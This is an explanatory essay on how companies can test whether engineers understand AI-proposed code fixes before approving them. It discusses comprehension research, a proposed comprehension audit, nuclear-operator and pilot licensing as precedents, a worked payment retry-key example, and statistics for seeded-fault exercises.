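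The six tests probably don't all measure a single ability, so it matters which one a company uses. *Evidence Profiles for Validity Threats in Program Comprehension Experiments* (2023) found seven usable pieces of evidence on whether the usual measures of comprehension correlate. Five indicated that they don't, and that they capture different things. So an engineer who explains the retry rule well may still be poor at finding faults in it, and a company that tests only one of these skills shouldn't assume she has the other.

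### Clues that software can collect

Tests take up engineers' time, and a company already records much of how they work. It could instead look at how long they spend on a review, how many comments they write, what they ask the AI tool, or how good their specifications are.

Some evidence supports review time as a measure. *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?* (2021) compared reviews in the Chromium OS project that caught a security fault with reviews that missed one. Longer reviews were more likely to catch the fault, but reviews with more comments on the file were less likely to. Perhaps arguing about a file distracts reviewers from its security. Reviewers did better if they had often reviewed the same file before, but worse if they had done many reviews overall. This fits the idea that knowledge of the particular system is what counts. *Do Code Review Measures Explain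 the Incidence of Post-Release Defects?* (2020) cites an older study in which reviewers' expertise was the best predictor of how many faults they found, while changes to the review process made almost no difference.

None of this establishes how much review time is enough. Ten minutes is a lot for one line and very little for 600, and someone who has written payment code for years may need only two. If the company required at least ten minutes, some people would leave the page open without reading it, and if it counted comments, they would add trivial ones, such as suggestions for variable names.

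The number of questions an engineer asks an AI tool is also a poor measure of understanding. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, people who asked about concepts learned much more than people who repeatedly had the AI check for errors, though both groups used it a lot. Balepur and colleagues found lower comprehension among students who pasted text into their prompts or accepted the agent's edits automatically. A company can therefore learn more from the content of the questions than from their number. But an engineer who knows that her manager reads her questions can have another AI tool write thoughtful questions for her.

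A good specification is better evidence of understanding, provided that the person wrote it herself. If she has written down what should happen after a refused payment, she has at least thought about refusals. Reviewers already use descriptions as a filter. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 64.9% of the people surveyed said they put off or skip AI-written changes with vague descriptions. Once reviewers require a clear description, people will have the AI write it. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners, who said they value their own reasoning above tests or explanations before they approve a change. The survey couldn't show whether they act that way when many changes are waiting.

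Bodkin and colleagues think the closest existing proxy for understanding is how often people have to step in while an AI agent works, which OpenAI reports for its own research. A person might step in because she has seen a flaw in the agent's reasoning, or only to tell it to try again after the program crashed. A company could also raise or lower the rate by rewarding people for stepping in or for leaving the agent alone, and it would learn little from the change about what people know. Bodkin and colleagues add that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has said what level of any figure it publishes would make it slow down.

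These are guesses about how people would respond, because none of the studies followed reviewers whose managers judged them by such figures. The guesses fit a general pattern called Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being reliable once it becomes a target. The figures can still help a company decide whom to test first, such as an engineer who approves 600-line changes in two minutes.

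### How presentation changes the pass rate

Even a proper test with a fixed pass mark doesn't have a fixed level of difficulty. The clearest recent demonstration comes from outside software. Ma, Majumdar and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrably Informed Consent in Privacy Policy Flows*, asked 293 parents to consider a learning app for their children. Everyone got the same full privacy policy and the same six-question quiz, and the mark for demonstrated comprehension was 80%, or five correct answers. Only the presentation differed, and the researchers assigned it at random:

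| How parents saw the policy | Reached 80% at the first attempt | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 17.4% | 52% |
| Key terms highlighted | 19.1% | 54% |
| Highlights with short explanations | 20.8% | 54% |
| Highlights in six sections, at least five seconds each | 30.6% | 63% |
| Highlights with explanations, in the same timed sections | 14.5% | 52% |
| Plain text, then a timed slide recap | 41.7% | 60% |

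The pass rate therefore ranged from 14.5% to 41.7% across the groups, but only the difference between the lowest and highest groups remained statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. Average scores varied much less. The group with the highest average didn't have the highest pass rate, because the pass rate doesn't reflect how far above or below the pass mark people score. The choice of questions also mattered, since about 78% of parents got the easiest question right at the first attempt and 32% got the hardest right.

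A company could produce similar differences without meaning to. If it shows the engineer a slide about declined cards just before asking her about them, she'll probably pass, whether she has learned something useful or will forget it within days. Ma and colleagues state that their quiz measured immediate performance, not lasting understanding. Luck can also affect the result when there are only six questions. Someone with an 80% chance of answering each question correctly would get fewer than five right about one time in three.

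In three of the groups, parents who failed could review the material and retake the quiz. About two-thirds of them improved, but only about a quarter reached 80%. Even these results may overstate what they learned, because they had seen the questions before and knew which ones they had got wrong. They also missed some questions they had answered correctly the first time, which suggests that some of their earlier answers were lucky guesses.

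Only 24% of the parents passed at the first attempt, but 85.4% later said they felt they understood the terms. Some of that confidence may be justified, since by then they had seen their mistakes on the quiz. In the groups where parents could agree to the policy whatever their score, 97.3% of those below the pass mark agreed, and so did 96.9% of those who reached it. So their agreement was no evidence that they had understood. An engineer handling other people's money has more at stake than parents considering an imaginary request for an app, but her click on "approve" may be no better as evidence.

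### Knowledge spread across a team

The engineer doesn't have to know everything herself if she can reach someone who knows the rest. Bodkin and colleagues would therefore examine the people responsible for a piece of work as a group and require that at least one of them understands each key aspect. That seems right for large systems, but the company then has to know how easily the group could lose that knowledge.

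Software teams have a rough measure of this called the truck factor, which is the smallest number of people who would have to leave (or be hit by a truck, hence the name) for the team to lose essential knowledge. Suppose that Ana and Ben both know the retry rule, Ben and Carla know how long the processor keeps its keys, and only Ana knows what the shop means by an order. The truck factor is one, because the team can't judge the retry fix without Ana.

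Companies rarely have such a neat list of who knows what, so programs usually estimate the truck factor from records of who wrote each file. One common method counts how many of the main authors would have to leave before more than half the files had no main author left. That could give the payment service a reassuring score of four even if nobody still at the company had ever worked on the retry rule.

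AI makes authorship a worse guide to who understands the code. The records may name the engineer who prompted the tool as a file's author, and in the experiment by Oertel and colleagues, people found fewer faults in code they had produced with AI than in code they had written themselves. They still did much better than with code they had never seen, so the records have some value. The records can also omit people who know a file well, such as someone who has reviewed it for years without writing any of it.

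The company could ask each person separately about the retry rule, the processor and the meaning of an order, and count the correct answers to each question, rather than rely on the record. It should count only people the engineer can reach. If only Ana knows about orders and she's asleep, the truck factor is zero that night.

### The missing experiment

None of these studies measured how well engineers understood a system they were responsible for and then checked whether those with higher scores caught more bad fixes. Without that evidence, a company that sets a pass mark is guessing whether engineers who pass will catch more bad fixes than those who fail.

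In the experiment, engineers from several teams would first take an unaided check with all six kinds of question about their own services. A few weeks later, when the questions are no longer fresh in their minds, they would review AI-proposed fixes to those services. The researchers could seed faults and count false alarms as in the comparison of long and short queues, but they would also shuffle the order of the files.

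During the review, the engineers should have their usual documents, tools and colleagues. *Code Review Comprehension* (2025) points out that reviewers look at the same work repeatedly, usually know part of the system already, and can question the author. A score for reading an isolated piece of code may not predict how well someone reviews under those conditions. When AI proposes the fix, the engineer may have only the tool to question, and the experiment could show whether its answers help her understand the fix or just persuade her to accept it.

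The researchers would then test whether the scores predict the faults caught better than years of experience and review time do. They could also look for a natural pass mark. If engineers below a certain score caught almost none of the faults and those above it caught most of them, that would support the sudden collapse that Lin and colleagues describe. A steady rise in faults caught with score would count against it.

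The company would need to repeat the whole exercise once the engineers knew that their right to approve changes depended on their scores, because some would then practise for the test. The practice would be useful if it helped them catch more bad fixes. If it only raised their scores, the company would do better to drop the questions and judge approvers only on whether they catch seeded faults, changing the faults often enough that nobody could learn them.

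## How a test of understanding could be run

Nobody has run that experiment yet, but companies already have AI-proposed fixes waiting for approval. They can start testing approvers now if they treat the pass mark as provisional and adjust it once they see which faults the approvers catch. The most detailed plan so far is the comprehension audit, which Bodkin and colleagues designed for the companies that build the most advanced AI systems. An independent auditor picks a piece of finished work and questions the people responsible for it. If they can't explain the work, the company has to stop releasing anything that depends on it.

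### From selection to the meeting

An audit covers what Bodkin and colleagues call a contribution, such as an experiment and its conclusions or a change to how a company trains a model. One contribution may contain hundreds of code changes. Whoever directed the work and accepted its results is responsible for all of it, no matter how much AI did.

The auditors need expert technical knowledge of the field. They first learn how the company's systems work, then follow its code changes, experiments and planned releases. They can do only a fixed number of audits each period. They choose some contributions because the work is important or new, and others because of a warning sign, such as a team merging far more code while writing fewer review comments per line. They should also choose some at random, because they can't learn from suspicious cases alone how common a problem is across the company.

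The auditors prepare without the contributors knowing. They read the specification, the code, the results and the records of past decisions, and draw up topics and follow-up questions. They may use AI to help them navigate this material, but they have to understand the work well enough to run the meeting themselves. The auditors can drop an audit if the records already show that people understood the work or if the risk is low, but not if they chose it at random. When they drop one, they write a short report giving their reasons.

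The contributors hear about the audit only when the auditors are ready to schedule it. The company proposes who will attend, and the auditors can add anyone who had a material role. The meeting must take place soon enough afterward that people can't use the time to learn what they should already have known, though the proposal doesn't give a number of days. If the meeting doesn't happen in time, the result is "Unable to Assess", and the company faces the same restrictions as after a failure until the meeting takes place.

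The meeting resembles the oral defence of a thesis and might last up to ninety minutes. The contributors explain what the work does, why they designed it that way, what it depends on and how it fails. They may use tools, including AI assistants, to find and display a file, but not to analyse it or to produce an answer. They have to disclose when an answer relies on something they learned after finishing the work, because the audit tests what they understood at the time. Each important aspect of the work needs only one person who can answer questions about it.

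### Three depths and three grades

The contributors need to know some parts of their work much better than others:

| Tier | What it covers | What the contributors must show |
|---|---|---|
| Deep understanding | Design, behaviour of the software, how the team made its decisions | Thorough knowledge, including unusual cases and failures |
| Familiarity | Main findings and analysis of results | Good general knowledge and signs of proper care |
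| Limited | The inner workings of an AI model and the root causes of its behaviour | No more than the industry as a whole knows |

The lowest tier deals with the objection that nobody fully understands a large AI model. A researcher has to explain the program that scored a model's strange answer, but not why the model gave it. An online shop could put the retry rule in the highest tier and the card processor's internal workings, which the shop's engineers can't see, in the lowest.

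A team passes if it can answer adequately on everything in the top tier and show that it has duly considered everything in the middle tier. A gap in a less important area can lead to a conditional pass, with a deadline for closing the gap. A team fails if it has even one critical gap or a pattern of weak answers about an important part of the work.

The proposed grading rules are more lenient when a team has a gap in its knowledge because a key colleague has left. The team may then get a conditional pass even if it can't explain core design decisions, as long as someone learns them. Bodkin and colleagues suggest allowing two months for this on important systems. The leniency is fair to the remaining team, but missing knowledge is just as dangerous whatever the reason for it. A company that tests approvers would do better to record the reason and grade the gap like any other.

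The contributors see a draft of the report and can ask for corrections. If they still disagree, they or their managers can appeal to a review board. The board relies mainly on the record of the original meeting, because a new meeting would give the team more time to study. The restrictions normally stay in force during the appeal.

After a failure, the company must pause every release that depends on the work, including internal ones, until the auditors verify that the team has fixed the problem. An executive is responsible for getting that done. If a unit fails repeatedly, or fails on a critical system, it loses the right to release anything and must withdraw the affected releases.

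### Two invented audits

Bodkin and colleagues include two fictional cases, which an AI model drafted and they edited. In one, a five-person team has built a program that runs many versions of a training experiment, scores them, and automatically passes the best one to other teams. AI agents wrote about 70% of the code. The team leader describes the design well and explains why the program combines several measures into one score. When an auditor asks what happens to a run that stops early, the team leader replies that the program leaves it out of the ranking.

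The auditor asks to see where in the code. A colleague opens it and finds that the program replaces missing scores with the median of the completed runs, so an unfinished run could beat finished ones on measures for which it has no scores. Nobody knows whether that has happened. The team fails the test of understanding, although the code had passed its automatic tests and someone had reviewed every change. The leader's first answer might have passed on a written questionnaire.

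In the other case, an engineer gets a strange result on one benchmark, runs it again, gets a normal result and publishes the second one. The engineer can list three possible causes and explain why there was no time to investigate, but can't justify ignoring the first run. The team passes, but the auditors treat the decision as poor scientific judgement and recommend better methods. The engineer recognises the poor judgement when they point it out.

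This distinction makes sense for an audit of lost understanding, but it allows a team to pass even when its conclusions are wrong. An approver also has to get the decision right, so a test for approvers should check whether her predictions are correct as well.

### How many audits are enough?

Suppose that a fraction $f$ of a company's contributions would fail an audit. A randomly chosen contribution passes with probability $1-f$. If the results are independent, $n$ contributions all pass with probability $(1-f)^n$, so the probability $P$ of seeing at least one failure is $1-(1-f)^n$. Solving for $n$ gives the number of audits the company needs:

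$$n = \frac{\ln(1-P)}{\ln(1-f)}$$

The company rounds the answer up. If a quarter of contributions would fail and the company wants a 99% chance of seeing a failure, the formula gives 16.01, so the company needs 17 audits. If only 5% would fail, the formula gives 89.8, so it needs 90. Both match the numbers Bodkin and colleagues publish.

A company that runs 17 random audits and sees no failures can't yet conclude that its people understand their work. If 16% of contributions would fail, all 17 audits would still pass about one time in twenty, so the upper bound on the failure rate is about 16% at 95% confidence. To lower that bound to 5%, the company would need 59 audits without a failure.

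A single failure is also hard to interpret. With a failure rate of 25%, 17 audits will almost certainly find at least one failure, but even with a rate of only 5%, the chance is 58%. One failure is a good reason to look more closely, but it doesn't show that understanding has been lost across the whole company.

The formula also assumes that an audit never passes a team that should fail. If auditors miss one such team in five, a true rate of 25% looks like 20%, and the company needs 21 audits instead of 17. The company needs fewer audits if it has few contributions to choose from. With 20 contributions, of which five would fail, 11 audits are enough for a 99% chance of finding at least one of the five.

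### Cramming, cost, captured auditors and blame

The contributors could study the night before, and an AI tool that explains code would make this much easier. To guard against this, the auditors give short notice, ask follow-up questions and look for records from the time of the work. But there is no evidence yet that auditors can distinguish what contributors already knew from what they have just learned. A trial could test this by giving the same notice to engineers who had no part in the work and then questioning them too. If many of them passed, the audit would mostly be measuring what people can learn in an evening.

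Cramming does less harm when the test comes before a fix goes into use. If the engineer on duty learns the retry rule on Tuesday evening and approves the fix on Wednesday, she understands the rule when she makes the decision. Cramming is a bigger problem in an audit of finished work, because the team may have learned only the part that the auditors chose.

Bodkin and colleagues propose a trial of 22 audits, which would occupy two auditors full-time for about three months. They estimate that the trial would take about 1,000 hours of the auditors' time and 150 hours of the company's, or roughly 45 and 7 hours per audit. At two audits a week, the 90 audits needed to detect a 5% failure rate would take 45 weeks. A leading AI company can easily pay for such audits, but a company with a dozen engineers can't. Bodkin and colleagues leave ordinary software companies to later research.

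The audits might also improve work that nobody audits. In a 1996 experiment that Bodkin and colleagues cite, people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and relied less on automation. It is unknown whether a small chance of an audit would have the same effect on engineers with forty changes waiting.

Auditors may not want to find failures. An internal auditor can face pressure from a manager with a release date, and an external one may depend on the company for fees or access. Proposed safeguards include rotating the auditors, a review board that watches for falling standards and, in the strongest version, a law that requires audits and stops companies from choosing their auditors. Companies now take part voluntarily, and the few qualified auditors have few possible clients. Bodkin and colleagues accept that this puts the auditors' independence in doubt. Anthropic and OpenAI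 have promised to give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, but neither promise includes testing what staff understand.

An audit could also make an engineer the scapegoat for a workload she didn't choose. To prevent this, the proposal would hold the whole group responsible, ban retaliation, and keep the results out of performance reviews. That would help, but everyone in the meeting will know who couldn't answer, and her failure might delay a release her manager badly wants. The company could leave names out of the report and ask how many changes each person had to check that month. If people had no time to understand the work, the manager who set the schedule should be held responsible for the failure.

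The scheme is untried, and Bodkin and colleagues call its grading rules immature. In their trial, two auditors would grade each topic separately, and the trial would count as a success only if they agreed at least 90% of the time. But if the auditors found no gaps in the staff's understanding, nobody could tell whether there were none or the audit couldn't detect them. Auditing those engineers who had no part in the work would also help settle this, since a good audit should fail most of them.

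### Examinations for reactor operators and pilots

Some industries have examined people in similar ways for decades. In the United States, only people licensed by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and supervised trainees may operate a nuclear reactor's controls. The federal rules, published online in eCFR's *Operators' Licenses*, set out a written examination and an operating test. Bodkin and colleagues cite these examinations as precedents, along with the Federal Aviation Administration's standards for certifying pilots.

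| | What the examination covers | Who examines | What a failure stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehension audit | A team's understanding of one piece of work | Independent auditors | Releases that depend on the work |
| Reactor operator | Knowledge of the plant, tasks in the plant, simulated emergencies | NRC examiners, though the plant's owner may write the tests and mark the written one | The person's licence or licensed duties |
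| Pilot | Questions on the ground, then a flight | A government inspector or an authorised private examiner | The certificate or rating that the person applied for |

The operators' written examination samples 14 subjects, from reactor physics to emergency procedures, and senior operators are tested on seven more. The pass mark is 80%, and NRC's *Operator Licensing Examination Standards for Power Reactors* does not allow rounding up. In the operating test, a new applicant normally carries out or simulates 15 tasks while describing her actions, and the examiner asks follow-up questions. She may use the plant's manuals, but she can't ask anyone for technical help, and she must know certain automatic actions and emergency steps from memory. She then usually works with a crew through two or three simulated events, each lasting an hour or more.

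Two of the grading rules for these simulations could also be used for approvers. If the applicant begins to make a mistake and a colleague corrects it, the mistake still counts against her. If she notices somebody else's mistake but doesn't correct it, the examiner may conclude that she agrees with it. Under the second rule, an engineer who wondered about declined cards but approved the retry fix anyway would get no credit for wondering.

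The plant's owner may write the tests, but the NRC must approve them. To keep the questions secret, NRC rules bar staff who have seen them in detail from coaching the applicants. A company that tests its approvers could easily forget this precaution, because the person who knows the payment service best may be the obvious choice to both teach and examine them.

An applicant who fails gets no licence and must wait two months before applying again. The wait is six months after a second failure and two years after each later one, and every new application must describe the extra training. Licensed operators take an operating test every year and a written examination in each training cycle of up to two years. Under NRC guidelines, they must pass every part to continue their licensed duties. Under the eCFR text, a power-reactor operator who works fewer than seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour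 shifts in a quarter needs at least 40 hours under supervision before returning to licensed duties. These rules may change, since NRC's *The Future of Operator Licensing* (2026) lists them among the regulations under revision.

Examiners for pilots also combine questions with a practical test. The test standards list what the applicant must know, which risks she must manage and what she must be able to do. If she fails a required part, she needs more training and an instructor's approval before she tries again.

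An operator who fails either examination has to stop, but the work continues because the plant can put another licensed operator on the shift. A failed audit stops the work itself, which makes more sense when nobody else understands it either, as in a shop where only one engineer can review payment code.

These professions have shown that people can run demanding oral and practical tests for many years, but their problem was easier. A reactor changes slowly, its physics is well known, and an operator's licence covers only one plant. A payment service may change every week, so an engineer's pass will go out of date much sooner. Her examiner may not know the right answers if an AI tool wrote much of the code.

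### A test for a single fix

A comprehension audit samples finished work, so it would come too late for the engineer on duty, who has to decide whether to approve the retry fix for use. The test described here is designed for that situation and draws on the audit, the reactor operators' examinations, the unaided checks that Lin and colleagues suggest, and the research on measuring understanding. Nobody has tried it in this form, and its times and pass marks are starting points for a company to adjust.

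The engineer first gets time to prepare, perhaps half a day for a fix to code that handles money. She can use whatever she likes, including the AI tool that wrote the fix. She can also run recorded orders through the old and new versions and learn from the differences. This test only needs to measure what she knows before she approves the fix, unlike the audit, which measures what people knew in the past.

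Meanwhile, an examiner who didn't produce the fix and gains nothing from its release writes five cases that appear neither in the fix's tests nor in the tool's explanation. Past failures and customer complaints are good sources. The examiner runs each case on a practice copy of the service and keeps the results hidden. The predictions are then marked against what the service did, which helps if nobody left at the company knows the service well. The copy has to imitate the card processor correctly, though, and somebody still has to choose cases that could reveal a problem.

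The engineer then has thirty minutes. She may look at the code and the payment records, but she can't use AI or ask a colleague. She has to:

1. Explain what causes the fault and how she ruled out other causes.
2. Predict what will happen in the five cases, with a reason for each.
3. Name something she could observe that would show the fix to be wrong.
4. Describe how to reverse the fix and what the reversal wouldn't repair.

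The examiner asks at least one follow-up question about each answer and decides in advance what a sound answer must contain. The pass mark depends on the harm that a bad fix could do:

| If the fix is wrong | Example | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| People notice quickly, and undoing the change repairs everything | A new layout for the receipt page | Ordinary review, with no test |
| Some customers lose money or time, but the shop can find and repay them | A change to discount codes | Sound answers throughout and four of five predictions right |
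| The harm is serious and could go unnoticed, or nobody can undo it | The retry fix | Sound answers throughout and all five predictions right |

With only five cases, luck matters. Someone who guesses between two possible outcomes will get at least four right 19% of the time and all five right 3% of the time, which is why the engineer must give reasons. Good engineers can also fail if the pass mark is high. An engineer who gets 90% of such cases right would get at least four out of five on 92% of tests, but all five on only 59%. If she can try once more with new cases, her chance of getting all five right on at least one attempt is about 83%. Each failure delays the fix, so a company shouldn't use the highest pass mark for every change.

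### The retry fix under the test

Suppose the examiner says that the processor keeps keys for one day and gives the engineer these five cases:

| Case | Correct prediction | An answer that fails |
|---|---|---|
| The processor charges the card, but its answer gets lost | The retry has the same key, so the processor returns its first answer and the customer pays once | "The customer pays once, because the tests pass" |
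| A customer double-clicks "pay" and creates two orders | The orders have different keys, so the customer pays twice | "The new key stops the second charge" |
| A customer tops up a declined card and tries again | The processor returns the stored refusal | "It works, because the card now has money on it" |
| A customer pays, then adds gift wrapping to the same order | The processor returns its earlier approval, and the shop wraps the gift without getting the extra money | "The customer pays the difference" |
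| The processor's answer gets lost, and staff run the charge again two days later | The key has expired, so the customer may pay twice | "The processor recognises the order" |

In the failing answer to the first case, the engineer predicts the right result, but the only reason the engineer gives is that the tests pass. The examiner therefore has no evidence that the engineer knows what the key does.

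She would pass the part about the cause by pointing to the pairs of charges under one order number, which a double click couldn't have produced. She would fail if she only repeated that the service was sending duplicate requests and the new key prevents them. The examiner could expose this gap in her understanding by asking how she knows double clicks weren't responsible.

When the examiner asks what would show that the fix is wrong, "more complaints" is too vague, because a customer who can't pay may shop elsewhere without complaining. A good answer includes a number to check and where to find it. Among customers who try again after a refusal, she could compare the share who succeed before and after the change. If half succeeded last month and almost none succeed tomorrow, the new key is blocking them.

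She would fail the reversal part of the test if she proposed only to put the old line back. She first needs to hold new payments for about forty seconds while the retries under way finish. She also needs to tell customers who received a stored refusal that they can try again.

An engineer who gives all the correct answers won't approve the fix. She will ask for one key per press of "pay" instead of one per order, and she will still have to deal with double clicks and late reruns. So the company has to record separately whether she passed the test and whether she accepted the fix. If it counted only approvals as successes, it would penalise the people who understand the service best.

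### Practice with seeded faults

The single-fix test shows what an approver can explain when asked. On an ordinary evening, nobody will prompt her to think about gift wrapping. The company can therefore put practice changes in her queue every month or so, some with deliberate faults and some without, and see which ones she rejects. It includes sound changes because an engineer who rejects everything would catch every fault. All the changes stay in a practice copy of the service.

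These exercises give very uncertain results at first. If an engineer finds four out of five seeded faults, her score is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval (the range of true detection rates reasonably compatible with her result) runs from 28% to 99%. She could be excellent, or she could normally miss most faults and have been lucky. If she finds 16 out of 20, her score is still 80%, but the interval narrows to between 56% and 94%.

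She would have to find 14 out of 14 such faults to show with 95% confidence that she catches more than 80% of them. At one fault a month, that would take more than a year, and her skill might change in the meantime. A team of five could collect 20 results in four months by combining their scores. But the combined score would only measure the team's average. One engineer might find nearly everything and another almost nothing, so the score would be little help in deciding who should be on duty on a given night.

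The intervals also account only for chance. If the seeded faults are all wrong signs and misspelt names, a perfect score won't show that the team would notice a stored refusal. The company can reduce this problem by copying faults that reviewers have missed before, but it can't be sure that the next real fault will resemble them.

### Declaring that the company can no longer verify

The company needs to set the rule for this declaration in advance, while no release depends on it. For a single fix, it can declare that it can't verify the fix if nobody it can reach passes the test before it has to decide. Each person may try twice, with new cases the second time. Everyone must have had the promised preparation time, because otherwise the company might mistake a long queue for a lack of knowledge.

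One such failure may only mean that the fix was unusually difficult. For a high-harm system such as the payment service, the company would declare that it can no longer verify fixes in general if either of these happened:

- Nobody passed the test for at least two of the last five fixes that required it.
- The approvers together found fewer than 15 of the last 20 seeded faults.

The first limit is a judgement, and a company could reasonably choose another. The second is set at 15 out of 20 because that is the lowest score whose 95% interval lies entirely above one half, which is good evidence that the team catches more faults than it misses. A team that catches 80% of faults would score below 15 about one time in five, and a team that catches only half would reach 15 about one time in fifty. This rule deliberately puts the burden of proof on the approvers. For a system where mistakes do little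 harm, the company could reverse it and make the declaration only when the score gives good evidence that the team catches too few faults.

Someone who isn't responsible for the release date should make the declaration and name the part of the system it covers. The shop's engineers might be unable to verify changes to its retry rule but still able to check the receipt page. The declaration should end only when enough approvers pass the test again, with cases and seeded faults they haven't seen before. It shouldn't expire on a set date, because people don't regain lost knowledge just by waiting.

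## After a failed test: rebuilding knowledge or reducing the risk

Suppose the shop has declared that it can't verify changes to its retry rule. Customers are still paying twice, and the shop still hasn't applied the AI tool's fix. The shop can rebuild its engineers' knowledge of the rule and, in the meantime, limit the damage an unverified change could do.

There seems to be little research on how long engineers take to relearn a running system, so a company has to rely mostly on practitioners' advice and experiments about related questions.

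### Predicting before running

The method that takes the least effort is for an engineer to pick one request, follow it through the code, and write down what she expects to happen before running it. *Understanding the AI-generated code you ship*, a working engineer's guide updated in 2026, gives a small example. A program greets users in English or Spanish and stores each greeting under the user's name for reuse. An engineer who follows one English request will find nothing wrong, but if she then follows a Spanish request from the same user, she will see the program return the stored English greeting. The guide includes tests based on this discovery, and three of its 14 tests fail when the label for a stored greeting leaves out the language.

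The retry fix has almost the same fault. The processor returns a stored answer even though the request has changed, because the key doesn't reflect the change. An engineer who had worked through the greetings example might well ask what the order number leaves out.

A wrong prediction shows her where she is mistaken, which plain reading rarely does. She could follow a handful of requests in an afternoon. The guide describes one engineer's practice and has no data on results, though the method forces her to produce an answer before she sees one. She can't learn what the designer intended this way. For example, the code shows that a customer can pay for an order in two attempts, but not whether anyone meant to allow it.

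### Recording what the system does now

A "characterisation test" records what a system currently does, right or wrong. The engineer runs a few hundred recorded orders through a practice copy of the service and saves the results as the expected answers. If a later change to the service alters one of these results, a test fails, and somebody has to decide whether the result should have changed.

She also learns from writing these tests, because she has to sort the results and will find some she can't explain. For example, the service might send a charge after a customer has cancelled. She can ask accounts or customer support, who may know why.

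The tests will keep protecting customers after she has forgotten the details, but only in the cases she recorded. They will also record the double charges as correct behaviour. Unless she labels the known faults, the next engineer or AI tool may preserve them.

### Rewriting a small piece by hand

Naur thought a new team should usually throw away a dead program's text and solve the problem afresh. He warned that reviving the program would be costly and might produce a different theory from the original. Ditching the code would be drastic for a payment service that customers use every day, but an engineer can rewrite the few dozen lines around the retry rule without having to release her version. She works from the shop's requirements, without AI and without looking at the existing code, then runs both versions on the recorded orders. Each difference in the results comes from either a mistake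 in one of the versions or a decision that nobody wrote down.

The experiment by Oertel and colleagues gives this method some support, because people found more faults in code they had written than in code they had never seen. But they had only just written their own code, so the experiment doesn't show how long the benefit lasts. Rewriting the retry rule might take a day or two, while rewriting the whole service could take many months. The method therefore suits small pieces of code that could do serious harm.

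### Written decisions and a second person

The 2026 guide recommends leaving the next engineer the assumption behind each accepted change, the reason for the approach, and a test. Writing this down takes minutes while the decision is fresh. Once the designer has left, the engineer can only guess at the reasons, and she should label her guesses as such. Naur's group A could spot a bad patch at once, so a paid afternoon with the former colleague might save her weeks of work.

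Old documents can do harm if nobody checks them. Amazon said that in one outage in 2026, one of its engineers followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Engineers should therefore compare any old document with what the service does before they rely on it.

A company can also rotate staff, with a second engineer taking over the payment service for a while and the first answering questions. This protects the company if either of them leaves. But if engineers rotate too quickly, such as every month, they may not get to know any part of the system well, and reviewers in the Chromium OS study were helped by experience with the particular file.

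### Practising outages

Simulated outages can replace some of the practice that engineers lose when AI agents handle the minor failures. Adaptive Capacity Labs' *Uptime Labs* (2025) describes the "staged world" drills run by Uptime Labs, a training company. The method dates from the early 1980s, when researchers used it to draw out the expertise of people in the nuclear industry. A team can schedule a drill, whereas real outages that challenge engineers are rare and come at bad times.

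Rootly, which sells software for managing outages, started a training programme with Uptime Labs in March 2026. According to Rootly, trainees handle simulated outages and then spend five to ten minutes with an experienced incident commander, who tells them what went well and what to improve. They can earn two certificates, based on their performance in drills rather than on a multiple-choice test. In an interview with Rootly, the founder of Uptime Labs compares the drills to flight simulators, saying that very few pilots have had an engine fail but all are ready for it. The comparison is reasonable, but both companies sell the training, so an employer has good reason to ask for evidence that trainees handle real outages better afterwards.

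*Incident Groundhog Day*, by Silatani, describes how 20 incident managers separately faced the same simulated outage at an invented online shop. Real outages never repeat exactly, so they don't allow such a direct comparison between people. Researchers could use a similar simulation to test whether practice helps, by training a randomly chosen half of a group and giving everyone a new outage a few months later.

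An engineer can learn how to manage an outage by practicing on a fictional shop, but she won't learn why her own service retries three times. To teach her that, her company has to break a practice copy of its own service. For example, it could make the simulated card processor stop responding for a minute, switch off the AI tools, and ask her to find every customer who paid twice.

Such exercises needn't take long. Nash, Butt and colleagues (2026), in *Using Staged World Exercises to Practice Effective Incident Response and Analysis Techniques*, fitted a staged outage and its later analysis into a 95-minute workshop. Slack's *There's No Such Thing as a Free Lunch!* describes engineers practising incident response by ordering lunch together, which takes little effort but teaches only coordination and nothing about the software. Still, even monthly practice is a lot to ask of engineers who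 have other work to do. According to slides from Datadog, a software company, for a 2025 USENIX conference, most people who respond to its outages are engineers whose main job is writing product features.

### Is two months long enough?

Bodkin and colleagues suggest a two-month deadline for relearning the work of someone who has left, if the system is important, but they base that figure on judgement rather than measurement. They suggest that the company set each deadline in advance, according to the risk. Reactor operators who have worked too few shifts must spend 40 hours under supervision, but that figure is no guide either, because the operators once knew the plant, while the shop's engineers may never have known the retry rule.

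Two months might be too short to rebuild knowledge of a whole payment service, but it is far too long for one rule. At forty changes every working day, about 1,700 will arrive before the deadline. A company could give its engineers a week for the retry rule and two months for the service, and stop or restrict the release of changes to each part until somebody passes the test.

### When an AI tool does the explaining

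An AI tool could explain the retry rule in a minute and answer as many questions about it as people have. Banning such explanations while people rebuild their knowledge would be wasteful, since participants in Shen and Tamkin's experiment who asked about concepts tended to learn more.

The objection is that the engineer may come away more confident without understanding more. The explanation may also be wrong. In *Why coding agents aren’t delivering the promised gains for engineering*, Law writes that coding agents often work from source code, logs and documentation, which show what a program is supposed to do but not necessarily what it did, so the agents guess the rest. He claims that AI hallucinations have led 93% of engineering organisations to misdiagnose a fault, but he gives no source for the figure, and he is the chief technology officer of a company that sells debugging tools. His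 advice to compare a diagnosis with a record of what happened is still sensible.

A correct explanation can also mislead her about how much she understands, because following a step is easier than producing one. It can help if she writes down her prediction before asking the tool for its own, then runs the case to see which prediction was right. If the tool describes a check that the code never makes, she has something to investigate. Afterwards she takes the test of understanding without AI. If she fails, the explanations haven't taught her enough, however clear they seemed.

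### Fewer customers and less time

While its engineers relearn the rule, the shop may still want to release changes that nobody has verified. A simple formula gives the number of customers a bad change would harm:

$$H = N \times s \times a \times t$$

Here $N$ is the number of orders a day, $s$ is the share of orders that go through the new version, $a$ is the share of those orders in which the fault harms a customer, and $t$ is the number of days until somebody stops it.

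Suppose the shop takes 10,000 orders a day. In 400 of them, the customer tries again after a refusal, and half of those attempts normally succeed. The retry fix would turn away those 200 customers, so $a$ is 0.02. If the shop uses the fix for every order and nobody notices for ten days, it turns away 2,000 people. Using the fix for only one order in a hundred over the same ten days would reduce that to 20, and using it for every order but stopping after an hour would reduce it to about eight.

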